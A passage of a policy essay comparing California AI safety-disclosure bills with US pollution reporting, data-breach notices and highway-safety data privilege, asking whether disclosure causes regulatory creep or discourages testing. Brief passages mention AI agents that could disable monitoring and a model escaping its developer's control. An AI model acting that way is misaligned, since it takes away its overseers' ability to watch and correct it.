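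SB 53 shares one of these features to a small degree. Its requirements for frameworks are general, so a court could have to decide how much detail is enough. But under the act's own penalties, that question would arise only if the attorney general sued, and the company could keep selling its model in the meantime. A competitor can't delay a rival's release simply by finding a gap in the rival's transparency report.

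A private plaintiff might try to get around this limit by arguing that a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI. A judge would have to decide whether the legislature meant to leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general. If such private suits succeeded, SB 53 would be much more like CEQA, especially if judges began to pause releases while they reviewed the paperwork.

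Under AB 1, one of California's December 2026 bills, a model would have to wait for a risk assessment, and the state's evaluators could judge the work behind it. SB 27, another of the bills, would set a fixed waiting period, so an opponent could not prolong it by finding one more risk to study.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone furthest towards a duty to reduce harm, because it would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Such a ban, like AB 1's emergency orders, would regulate AI more strictly than SB 53 does, but environmental review became slow for other reasons. An AI law would work like CEQA if it required an assessment with loosely defined contents, banned release until the assessment was adequate, and let almost anyone challenge it in court. If AB 1 passes, legislators could avoid that combination by keeping enforcement with the state, listing what an assessment must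 contain and setting a deadline for any official review.

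## Pollution reporting in the United States

Two American programmes require companies to report their pollution but, unlike environmental review, don't make them wait for approval. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, and its figures helped make the case for stricter limits on toxic air pollution in 1990. Greenhouse gas reporting, required since 2009, led more directly to a substantive rule when Congress decided in 2022 to charge oil and gas companies for methane based on their own reports. But Congress postponed the charge before anyone had paid it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now proposes to end most of the reporting.

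Published pollution figures can embarrass a company into cleaning up. Regulators can also use them to decide where to act, and legislators can limit or tax the quantity reported. Voluntary clean-ups reduce the need for stricter rules, but such rules are also easier to write when targets and measurements already exist.

### What factories had to report

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about chemicals. According to MapCruzin, a website of environmental maps, Congress kept the right-to-know provisions despite heavy opposition from industry and the Reagan administration's EPA.

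The inventory first covered manufacturers with at least ten employees that made or used a listed chemical in large quantities. For each chemical, a factory had to report how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. The list began with more than 300 chemicals and categories, which the federal government took from similar lists in New Jersey and Maryland, according to EPA's *Toxic Release Inventory (TRI), 1990. Data file*. The law set no limit on releases and required no new monitoring, so a factory without measurements could file an estimate.

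Congress added data on recycling, treatment and other waste management to the reporting requirements from 1991 (EPA, 2022), and the EPA later added more chemicals and industries. In 2006 the EPA let more companies file a shorter form, but Congress reversed that change in 2009. The expansions increased paperwork but did not limit how much a factory could emit.

### What publication did to share prices and pollution

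Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether the first figures, which the EPA published in June 1989, were news to journalists and investors. To test the effect on investors, he used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market on a given day and attributes any difference from their actual movement to the news. For example, if the shares of a company worth $1 billion usually move in step with the market but fall 0.5% on a day when the market is flat, the news has apparently cost its shareholders $5 million.

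Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures, and that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost value when the data came out. Investors must have expected the pollution to cost these companies money, perhaps through clean-up work, lawsuits or new regulation. The losses may therefore partly reflect investors' expectations of regulatory and liability creep. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market's later reactions varied between them.

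By the EPA's count, releases fell by about 43% in the programme's first eleven years. The raw totals can mislead, however, because the inventory's coverage changed. EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* gives nearly 5 billion pounds for 1988, from more than 22,000 facilities. The 1999 total was 7.77 billion, but by then the inventory also covered metal mines, power plants and other added industries. The original industries accounted for only 30% of it, or about 2.3 billion pounds, according to EPA's *1999 Toxics Release Inventory*. Comparing the two totals would therefore suggest that pollution had risen by more than half, even though the figure for the original industries had roughly halved. That fall is itself only approximate because the list of chemicals had also changed.

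Part of a reported fall in pollution may not be real. A factory can lower its reported figure by replacing a cautious estimate with a lower one, or by reclassifying waste as recycled. Reclassification has been easier to spot since 1991, because factories have had to report what they recycle. Weight is also a poor measure of danger, since a factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen will report a 90% reduction.

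Even where reductions were real, they may not have been voluntary, because stricter air pollution rules took effect in the same years. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* says that earlier research consisted mainly of share price studies. Such studies can show that investors disliked what companies reported, but not that the reports led factories to pollute less. Bui therefore linked oil refineries' reports to data on individual plants to test the common belief that disclosure had caused the reductions.

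### From the inventory to limits on toxic air pollution

The EPA soon used the inventory to choose targets. Its 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 (Grayson, 1992, *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*). Participation was voluntary. The agency launched the programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so companies could count reductions they had already made.

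Environmental groups wanted binding limits. On 22 March 1989, Dean and Burke (1989) of the National Wildlife Federation, using an EPA data summary dated four weeks earlier, called the country's regulation of toxic air pollutants "a total failure". The EPA made a similar argument in more measured language. Its *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* uses inventory data to show that American industry emitted more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year. It adds that the agency had regulated only seven such pollutants in the history of the programme.

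In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to set emission standards based on what the cleanest plants already achieved. Most of these pollutants were already in the inventory. The amendments are an example of regulatory creep because required disclosures had helped make the case for a far stricter rule.

It is harder to say whether Congress would have acted without the inventory. The EPA was already known to have regulated only seven pollutants, and Congress was already rewriting the act to deal with acid rain and smog. The inventory probably led Congress to strengthen the provisions on toxic air pollution rather than to create them. It also gave good reason for them by showing how much of this pollution the old rules had missed.

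The inventory also influenced state law. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in July 1989 and built it around the federal list of chemicals, so it didn't have to write its own. The published figures probably didn't prompt the bill, since the first national data came out only a month before it passed. The act requires large users of toxic chemicals to pay an annual fee and plan how to use less, though they don't have to carry out the plan.

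The 1986 law also lets private citizens sue a company that fails to file its forms, which gives companies a reason to report. The Supreme Court weakened this power in 1998, in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*. A Chicago company had filed none of its forms on time, but it submitted them after an environmental group threatened to sue. The court ruled that the group's suit could not go ahead because nothing the group asked for would remedy the harm it had suffered from the late filing.

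There is no good count of injury suits that relied on what companies did report, but the inventory is poorly suited to them. An annual total doesn't show how much of a chemical a neighbour breathed or whether it made them ill, and the release may have been legal under the factory's permit. A lawyer can use the figures to choose which factory to investigate and to help prove that its owner knew of the releases. An AI company's report on a dangerous test result could be more useful to a plaintiff if it described the same failure that later injured someone.

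### A charge calculated from companies' own reports

Greenhouse gas reporting began with a 2007 spending law in which Congress told the EPA to collect the data. The agency issued its rule in 2009, and the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program now covers about 8,000 industrial facilities. Subpart W of the rule covers oil and gas sites. By 2023 it applied to nearly 2,300 facilities emitting the equivalent of 322 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtains and publishes government records.

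Thirteen years after the reporting rule, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created the Waste Emissions Charge. It applied to oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year under Subpart W and emitted more methane than the law allowed. For a site that produced gas, the allowance was 0.2% of the gas it sent to sale. The charge for each metric ton above the allowance was to be $900 for emissions in 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

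The charge can be written as:

Charge = rate × (reported methane − allowance)

Suppose a production site sends 10 billion cubic feet of gas to sale. Its allowance is 20 million cubic feet, which weighs about 384 metric tons if it is all methane. If the site reports 1,000 tons, it has exceeded the allowance by 616 tons and owes $924,000 at the 2026 rate. The EPA treats a ton of methane as equivalent to 28 tons of carbon dioxide, so the site's methane counts as 28,000 tons of carbon dioxide, which is also above the reporting threshold. The table shows what the site would owe if it reported other amounts, assuming it emits no other greenhouse gas.

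| Methane reported (metric tons) | Amount above the allowance | Charge at $1,500 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| 890 | 506 | None, because the site falls below 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent |
| 900 | 516 | $774,000 |
| 1,000 | 616 | $924,000 |
| 1,160 | 776 | $1,164,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,616 | $5,424,000 |

The law allowed some exemptions, and a company could offset excess emissions at one site with unused allowance at another, so actual bills might have been lower.

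This is the clearest example of a later rule built on a disclosure mandate. Congress defined who would pay by referring to a report that companies already had to file. Like Volokh's street cameras, the reporting programme made the next step easier. Congress could have taxed methane without it, but would first have had to decide whom to cover and how to count their emissions, and then wait for the data.

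SB 53 gives legislators much less to work with, because the frameworks and risk summaries it requires are mostly prose. Legislators can't calculate a fee from prose by applying a rate such as $1,500.

### The reward for reporting less

When a company pays according to the emissions it reports, it has a financial reason to care how it measures them. The charge was meant to make companies cut emissions, but a lower estimate of the same emissions also reduces the bill. The incentive is strongest near the reporting threshold. In the example, a site that reports 890 tons instead of 900 saves $774,000. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly file a false report, but a company may choose whichever lawful method gives the lowest figure.

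Congress anticipated part of this problem in the 2022 law, which required the EPA to revise Subpart W so that reports would be based on measurements and reflect total emissions. The agency's 2024 revision added sources that companies had not been required to count, including very large leaks. A Stanford-led study from the same year, cited by the National Security Archive, estimated that oil and gas facilities emit, on average, three times as much methane as the EPA predicted.

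One industry consultant expected the new methods to multiply some companies' reported emissions by four to ten, while another expected a rise of roughly 16%. Because the allowance stays the same, a 16% increase at the example site would raise the charge by 26%, and a fourfold increase would raise it almost sixfold. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an analyst called the revision a "major PR headache" and wondered how companies would explain the higher figures to investors. Companies would therefore have had reasons to resist the new methods even without the charge.

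Letting companies choose how they estimate emissions can also lead to underreporting. In many reports, companies estimate leaks by multiplying the number of pieces of equipment by an average leak rate. Suppose this gives 1,000 tons for each of two companies' sites, when one leaks 600 and the other 1,400. If each company may choose between the average and its own measurements, the one with the cleaner site will measure and report 600 tons, while the other will keep the average. Together they will report 1,600 tons instead of 2,000, even though every measurement is accurate.

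In January 2025 the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, asked the incoming Trump administration for greater use of "facility- and company-derived emission factors" and advanced measurement technology. The National Security Archive interprets this as a request for looser reporting. More measurement could also improve the data, if companies have to measure their high-emitting sites as well as their low-emitting ones.

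Outside checks reduce the problem. Under the EPA's Super Emitter Program, certified third parties use satellites and other technology to find large leaks. An association of independent drillers said in 2024 that the programme served "an important function" but should not trigger mandatory repairs or reports. A year later the association recommended removing the programme from all requirements, complaining that it was "subject to litigation".

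California's SB 27 could create a similar incentive for AI developers, because its cap on research computing would take effect well before independent verification of their reports began. Until then, a company could stay within the cap by counting an experiment as safety work, without changing what it did.

### Congress and the EPA retreat

The EPA issued the rule for collecting the charge in November 2024. On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed a joint resolution of Congress that cancelled the rule but left the charge in the statute. According to the EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, companies no longer had to make the filings due that September. In July 2025, less than three years after enacting the charge, Congress postponed it to 2034.

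In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending the reporting requirement for 46 of the 47 categories of emitters, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. The exception was oil and gas, because the 2022 law required reporting there. But EPA (2025) also proposed ending reporting by gas distributors and suspending it until 2034 for the rest of the oil and gas industry. The agency estimated total savings of up to $2.4 billion, or about $303 million a year.

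By early December 2026 the EPA had not finalized the repeal. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to 30 October 2026. On 8 October EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027, partly so that companies could benefit from any changes to the rule. The programme still exists in law, but companies have not yet had to file a report for 2025.

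At the same time, the federal government was loosening its limits on greenhouse gas emissions themselves. On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the 2024 limits for power plants and proposed to remove the rest (EPA, 2026). Six weeks later, Scripps News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) reported that the administration was preparing to weaken limits on methane from drilling.

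### Why opponents of a rule might attack its data

The EPA says it proposed ending greenhouse gas reporting because the programme "is not directly related to a potential regulation", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*. The agency also argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't require it to collect most of the data. If reports are worth collecting only when they may lead to a rule, an administration that doesn't want a rule has no reason to collect them. Opponents of disclosure mandates make a similar assumption when they treat each report as a step towards a rule.

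Ending the reports would also make it harder for a later government to restore the rules, which is Volokh's cost argument in reverse. In Atmos, an environmental magazine, the climate lawyer David Doniger worries about losing the data along with the systems and jobs that produce them. If the EPA adopts its proposal, oil and gas producers will submit no federal data for 2025 through 2033. Congress could still make the charge take effect sooner, but the EPA would first have to rebuild the system for calculating it. The proposal would have this effect even if the agency's only motive were to save companies money.

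Many of the companies that file the reports want to keep the programme. ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the EPA to preserve it. Companies use the data to answer investors and to support claims for tax credits, and the European Union's methane rules require verified figures for imported fuel. Harold Hamm's fracking company, Continental Resources, wanted it eliminated. Smaller producers have more reason to object, since many run old, low-output wells. These wells produce about 6% of American oil and gas but emit roughly half of the industry's methane.

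The large companies defended the programme while lobbying to loosen the way it counts methane. Both positions fit their interests, because they gain from a credible public record but lose when better measurement raises their reported emissions. Mike Sommers, the American Petroleum Institute's president, said that companies would prefer stricter regulation to a decade or more of uncertainty.

Some in the industry had hoped to use creep to their advantage. In 2017 the BP executive David van Hoogstraten described a voluntary methane programme as a way to "stave off future regulation". If that failed, he hoped to influence the eventual rule, because companies start with voluntary measures and then "that (and not much more) becomes the regulation". An AI developer that writes its own safety framework before legislators set a standard could benefit in the same way if the legislators copy what it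 already does.

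## Data-breach notices and the investigations companies stopped writing down

A data-breach notice is far more useful to a plaintiff than a factory's annual pollution total, because it tells people that a company has lost control of their personal information. American companies have had to send such notices for more than twenty years, and the notices have led to stricter rules and many lawsuits. Hacked companies still pay experts to find out what went wrong, but their lawyers often tell the experts not to write down what they find. This side effect of the notices could matter for AI safety.

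### From notices to security duties and damages

California passed the first state breach-notification law in 2002, after an intruder got into a state employee payroll database. From July 2003, a company had to tell Californians if an unauthorised person had obtained certain unencrypted information about them, such as a Social Security number. The law set no standard for protecting the data.

In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. After officials in other states asked about their own residents, ChoicePoint notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Most states passed notice laws over the next few years. The last state and territories followed in 2018, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report*.

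California also added substantive rules. A 2004 law required businesses to take reasonable security measures to protect personal information. The state's 2018 privacy act let people recover damages of $100 to $750 each, without proving financial loss, if a breach resulted from a company's failure to take such measures. A breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost a company between $10 million and $75 million. Some companies must also certify by April 2028 that they have had a cybersecurity audit that meets the act's requirements, according to BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), the law firm's annual review of its own cases.

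This is close to the sequence that critics of AI disclosure laws predict, and the notices clearly helped cause part of it. People outside California might never have heard about the ChoicePoint breach without California's law. But the security duty had other origins too, since by 2003 federal regulators had already written security rules for financial companies and health-care providers. The 2018 act came from a campaign mainly about companies collecting and selling personal data. A property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot, and legislators passed the act in return for the measure's withdrawal.

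In practice, the right to damages still depends on the older law, because most people whose data is stolen would never know to sue if the company didn't have to tell them.

### How often a notice leads to a lawsuit

For the first several years, a notice seldom led to a lawsuit. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) studied the court records of more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 and found that only about 4% of reported breaches had led to a federal suit. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, which would raise a 4% chance to about 13%. The odds were one-sixth as high when the company had offered free credit monitoring, although those companies may also have handled their breaches better in other ways. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss, or when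 a judge had let them sue on behalf of everyone affected.

In that period, plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have chosen cases in which someone had lost money. More recent figures suggest they are now less selective. BakerHostetler's clients notified people of 482 incidents in 2025, of which 68 (14%) led to lawsuits and 135 led to inquiries by regulators. A year earlier, 51 of 518 (about 10%) had led to lawsuits, according to the firm's announcement on Business Wire. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue faced suits even when they had notified fewer than 1,000 people. BakerHostetler also reports a trend it calls "File First, Ask Questions Later", with more cases in which the named plaintiff's data turned out not to be involved.

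The 14% is not directly comparable to the earlier 4%, because one law firm's clients may have unusually serious breaches and the older study counted only federal suits. National totals are also uncertain. *DMCAR Trend #6*, from another law firm, Duane Morris, counts about 1,822 data-privacy class actions in 2025, up from 1,488 in 2024 and 1,320 in 2023. But a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Understanding emerging digital litigation trends in the US* puts data-breach class actions alone at more than 3,000 in 2025. One large breach can lead to dozens of overlapping suits, so a total depends partly on whether they are counted separately.

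California's damages may explain some of the growth. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* dates a dramatic rise in lawsuits to 2020, the year the damages became available, and suggests the act may be the reason. Only Californians can claim the money, but lawyers have brought nationwide class actions. Hackers also became more active in those years, so the act is probably not the only cause.

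Breach notices are a clearer example of liability creep than crash reports or pollution figures. Laws require companies to send them, and plaintiffs' lawyers use them to file suits, many of which could not have started otherwise. But a notice usually proves only that a breach occurred. To win, a plaintiff generally needs to know how the hackers got in and what the company had neglected, and the company's own investigation is often the best account of both.

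### The report Capital One had to hand over

In July 2019 the bank Capital One confirmed that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the bank and its lawyers signed an agreement with the cybersecurity company Mandiant. Mandiant would investigate under the lawyers' direction and send its report to them rather than to the bank.

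This arrangement can prevent plaintiffs from obtaining a report. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to experts who help the lawyer give it. A separate rule, work-product protection, covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. Capital One relied on work-product protection when customers suing it demanded Mandiant's report.

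On 26 May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce the report. A month later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). The court first asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and it plainly was. But Capital One also had to prove that it would not have received essentially the same report if nobody had been expected to sue, and it failed to do so.

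Capital One had been Mandiant's client since 2015. Terms they signed in January 2019, about six months before the bank confirmed the breach, already covered the same services as the new agreement made through the bank's lawyers, including a final report. Capital One first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, and later relabelled further payments as legal costs. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant received the report. The judge concluded that Capital One had used its lawyers to arrange work that Mandiant already owed it directly. The plaintiffs received the report under a protective order, which limits how they can use and share it.

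Capital One had warned that such a ruling would push companies to give up their standing contracts with investigators or to bring in an unfamiliar firm after a breach. The judge answered in a footnote that companies could still protect their documents by using different vendors, different instructions or separate teams.

Before this ruling, courts had already ordered the health insurer Premera and the dental insurer Dominion to hand over similar reports, though they had let Target and Experian withhold theirs. Later decisions mostly went against companies. Dissent (2025), a blogger who summarised Greenberg Traurig's article, lists three more from 2021 to 2023 and repeats the firm's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic investigator.

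### What lawyers asked investigators not to write

The best evidence of how companies responded comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. By then lawyers often led the response to an attack. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, reported that outside lawyers had directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

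None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer said that clients received written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now received none. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

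Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. Suppose an investigator recommends nine improvements and the company makes three. If hackers later exploit one of the weaknesses it didn't fix, the list will show that the company knew what to do and didn't do it. Lawyers therefore asked investigators to give their advice by phone, or summarised it themselves in a memo that a court was more likely to protect from disclosure. Investigators compared these summaries to a game of telephone because the lawyers often made technical mistakes.

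The lawyers also did much of what the judge in the Capital One case had suggested. They hired a new investigator after a breach, wrote separate contracts and limited who could discuss the findings. Some investigators said this slowed the work while evidence was disappearing, because a new firm had to learn the client's network during an attack and send its questions through the lawyers. Others avoided proposing extra tests because they depended on a few law firms for work.

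Most of the investigators worried that the company would forget what it had learned. Staff leave, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block can't be passed on reliably over the phone. Without a report, the technical team also has less to show managers when it asks for money. The reports that were written are a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to commission one when the company had defended itself well, so the worst failures, from which others could learn the most, were the least likely to be written up.

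Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They didn't record the conversations because some participants would have refused to talk, but one researcher took notes throughout, and they later sent participants a summary to check. They didn't interview companies' general counsels. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to test the findings, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses the same number of interviews and shares three authors.

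The Capital One ruling is also only part of the explanation. Many cyber-insurance hotlines connect a hacked company directly to a law firm, and some law firms handle thousands of incidents a year using a fixed routine that produces little documentation. Several interviewees thought these firms exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work.

Public notices have become less informative over the same period. In 2020, nearly every breached organisation clearly explained how the attack had happened, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that tracks breaches. The share of notices without this information was 45% in 2023, 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) reports a share of 76% for the first half of 2026.

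The center blames weak state laws, not lawyers, so its figures are consistent with the interview study but don't confirm it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found no stated cause in only 34% of breaches in the same six months. The gap may be partly because the Clearinghouse sorts breaches into broad causes such as "hacking", and a notice can mention hacking without explaining how the hackers got in.

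### When a company is better off not looking

A company that stops writing reports may still learn what went wrong. It would be worse for safety if companies stopped testing, and a simple model shows when that could happen. A company that cares only about its own costs will test for a problem when

p(B − L) > c

Here p is the chance that the test finds a problem, B is the company's gain from finding and fixing it, L is the liability that a record of the problem adds, and c is the cost of the test.

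Suppose a test costs $4 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and that fixing the flaw is worth $50 million to the company. If a written record of the flaw creates no liability, the test is worth 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million on average, for a net gain of $6 million. If the record adds $20 million in liability, the net gain falls to $2 million. At $30 million, the net gain reaches zero, and the company stops testing even though the flaw is as dangerous as before.

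The formula leaves out the liability that comes from not testing. A jury may decide that a reasonable company would have looked for the flaw, and under the European Union's new product-liability rules, a company without test results may struggle to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. Let N be the extra liability a company faces when its product has a flaw it never looked for, and assume that B doesn't include it. The company will then test when p(B − L + N) > c. The table uses the same figures and sets N at $15 million.

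| Liability added by the record (L) | Net gain from testing, ignoring N | Net gain from testing if N is $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6 million | $9 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| $30 million | $0 | $3 million |
| $45 million | −$3 million | $0 |

L also depends on what the company does next. A record of a flaw may help the company's defence if it fixed the flaw promptly, but could be ruinous if it ignored it. The formula assigns no value to clean results, although they reassure customers and regulators. B covers only the company's own gain, so if the flaw could hurt millions of people who would never be compensated, society would want the test done in many cases where the company would not.

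The interviews suggest that security testing before a breach is usually still worth it to companies. Courts rarely protect such tests from discovery. Premera, for example, could not withhold its routine technology audits from the two years before its breach. Yet most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought fear of disclosure deterred this testing more in theory than in practice. One lawyer explained that an assessment was very unlikely to identify the weakness that hackers later used, which makes L small on average. A minority disagreed, and several lawyers admitted to softening the results. One had received an assessment covered in red warnings, called it "a plaintiff's dream" and asked the testers to leave it as a draft.

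After a breach, a written report becomes riskier because lawsuits are likely and the report will describe the failure that caused them. The company still has to investigate to remove the hackers, but it can get much of the benefit by hearing the findings over the phone. It therefore weighs the extra value of a written report against the added liability, and many lawyers thought the liability was greater.

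### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

A company might avoid learning about a risk even if it couldn't be sued over it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) begins with companies that face no liability and can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with good news will publish it and a company with bad news will keep quiet. Customers grow suspicious of the silence, but they can't tell whether the company is hiding something or never ran the test, so its sales fall less than they would if customers knew the bad news. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that finds bad news has to publish it and lose more sales.

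For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company will earn $100 million if customers know it is safe and $40 million if they know it is risky. Under a disclosure mandate, customers can infer that a company reporting no results has not tested, and it earns $60 million. Testing would raise its average earnings to $70 million, so the test is worth $10 million. Under voluntary disclosure, customers trust a silent company a little less, and it earns $55 million. But a company that tests can publish good results and withhold bad ones, earning $77.5 million on average, so the test is worth $22.5 million. If the test costs $15 million, the company will run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

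Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies know about their products' risks, but voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to investigate those risks. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. The same is true when companies are liable only for negligence, because in their model every company takes proper care to avoid liability, so none is held liable. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers know they will be compensated for any harm and don't need to know the risk. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well, because developers may be careless and nobody could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

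The problem would disappear if the government could also decide which tests companies must run, since a company can't avoid bad news by skipping a required test. Polinsky and Shavell warn that regulators rarely know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

The EU requires developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate them and document the results, whereas California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide which tests to promise in its own framework. A developer can therefore disclose less by promising fewer tests, and can reduce its exposure to penalties by making vaguer promises. AB 1, the bill that would rewrite SB 53, would require risk assessments before internal use and before release. Opponents could fairly call that regulatory creep, but it would also close a gap left by laws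 that require only disclosure.

### Whether AI developers have reason to do the same

The interview study is about hacked companies, so it can't establish that AI developers test less or write less down for fear of lawsuits. Such a change would be hard to see from outside, because skipped tests and findings shared only in conversation leave no written results. The most direct evidence would be testimony from a developer's employees or an internal instruction disclosed in a lawsuit.

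OpenAI, the developer with the most lawsuits to fear, has kept publishing damaging findings. After Florida sued it and California subpoenaed it, it published reports in autumn 2026 on agents that could disable monitoring and on models becoming harder to supervise. It also says it published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, which is the opposite of what many breach lawyers advise. These publications don't show what its engineers have been told to leave out of internal documents.

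AI developers have more reason to worry about their test results than most hacked companies have to worry about their security audits. An audit rarely describes the exact weakness that hackers later use, but an AI test may describe the failure that later injures someone, in the same model. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o in longer conversations, for example, came close to describing what the Raine family said had happened to their son. L in the formula is therefore larger for AI developers. B may be larger too, since a developer that misses a serious flaw could harm many of its users at once.

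An investigation after a model has escaped its developer's control is more like the response to a data breach, because lawsuits are likely and the report will concern the failure itself. Breach laws have a weakness that AI rules should avoid. They generally require companies to tell people that a breach has happened, but not to give a full account of how. This leaves the most useful information to the company's discretion, just when its lawyers have most reason to withhold it. Federal law gives some protection to incident reports that companies send to the government, but that protection doesn't oblige anyone to write a thorough one. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a "short and plain statement" describing a critical safety incident, which a developer could supply without ever writing down the cause.

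## Laws that keep safety reports out of court

Lawyers tell hacked companies not to write down what went wrong, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. Legislators can address this concern by barring plaintiffs from using such reports in court. In 1987, Congress did this for records of dangerous roads, after states complained that a federal safety programme was helping people sue them. Some AI bills go further and offer developers immunity from certain lawsuits if they publish safety information.

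### How lists of dangerous roads became evidence

In 1973 Congress began paying states and local governments to repair their most dangerous roads. To qualify, an agency had to survey all its public roads, identify the hazardous places, rank them and schedule the repairs. The list was useful to engineers, but it also proved that the agency knew about each danger. Suppose a county lists 200 bad intersections and can afford to fix ten a year. Someone injured at number 150 could use the list to prove that the county had notice of the danger, even though that intersection was not due for repair until the fifteenth year.

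Many states resisted gathering the information because they expected plaintiffs to use it. The National Academies' *Summary of Federal Law Restricting Use of Highway Safety Data* (2016) quotes a 1995 digest that blamed the programme for large judgments against public bodies and called the programme's records "a veritable wellspring of proofs" for plaintiffs' lawyers. This was liability creep, because agencies created the records to meet a federal requirement and plaintiffs then used them against those agencies.

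The evidence that lawsuits made the surveys worse is less direct. In 1986 the Secretary of Transportation reported that many states did not track accident locations on all their highways. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason, but tracking accidents also costs money, and the agencies that complained about lawsuits stood to gain from legal protection.

Congress responded with section 409 of the federal highway code, which it renumbered as section 407 in 2021, according to the U.S. Code's *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023). The original version barred courts from admitting the programme's records as evidence in damages suits over accidents at places the records mentioned. Some state courts still let plaintiffs obtain the records before trial, so Congress extended the ban to discovery in 1991. Other state courts protected only documents that an agency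 had written for the programme, not those it had gathered from elsewhere, so in 1995 Congress added records that an agency had "collected".

### The crash in Pierce County

On 5 July 1996, Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. Several months earlier, the county had asked for federal money to improve the intersection and been turned down. It applied again in April and won approval three weeks after her death.

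Her family's lawyers wanted the intersection's accident history, which could show that the county had known of the danger. The county refused, citing section 409. The family sued under the state's public-records law and then brought a separate negligence suit, arguing that the county should have installed proper traffic controls. Washington's Supreme Court ruled for the family on the records, holding that Congress could not protect documents that local officials had created for their own purposes just because another agency later collected them for a federal programme.

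The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2003, in *Pierce County v. Guillen*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, first had to decide what section 409 covered. The difficulty is clearest with a crash report that a sheriff's deputy writes for law enforcement. The sheriff keeps the original, and the public works department gets a copy for its funding application.

| Who proposed the reading | Sheriff's original | Public works department's copy |
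|---|---|---|
| Pierce County | Protected | Protected |
| The Guillen family | Available | Available |
| US government, adopted by the court | Available | Protected |

Thomas rejected the family's reading because it would have left the 1995 amendment with no effect, and the county's because privileges "impede the search for the truth" and courts therefore interpret them narrowly. He wrote that Congress had wanted to stop plaintiffs from using the programme as an "effort-free tool", but not to leave them worse off than if the programme had never existed. The family could therefore ask the sheriff for records the sheriff had made and kept for police work, but could not obtain the collection the public works department had assembled.

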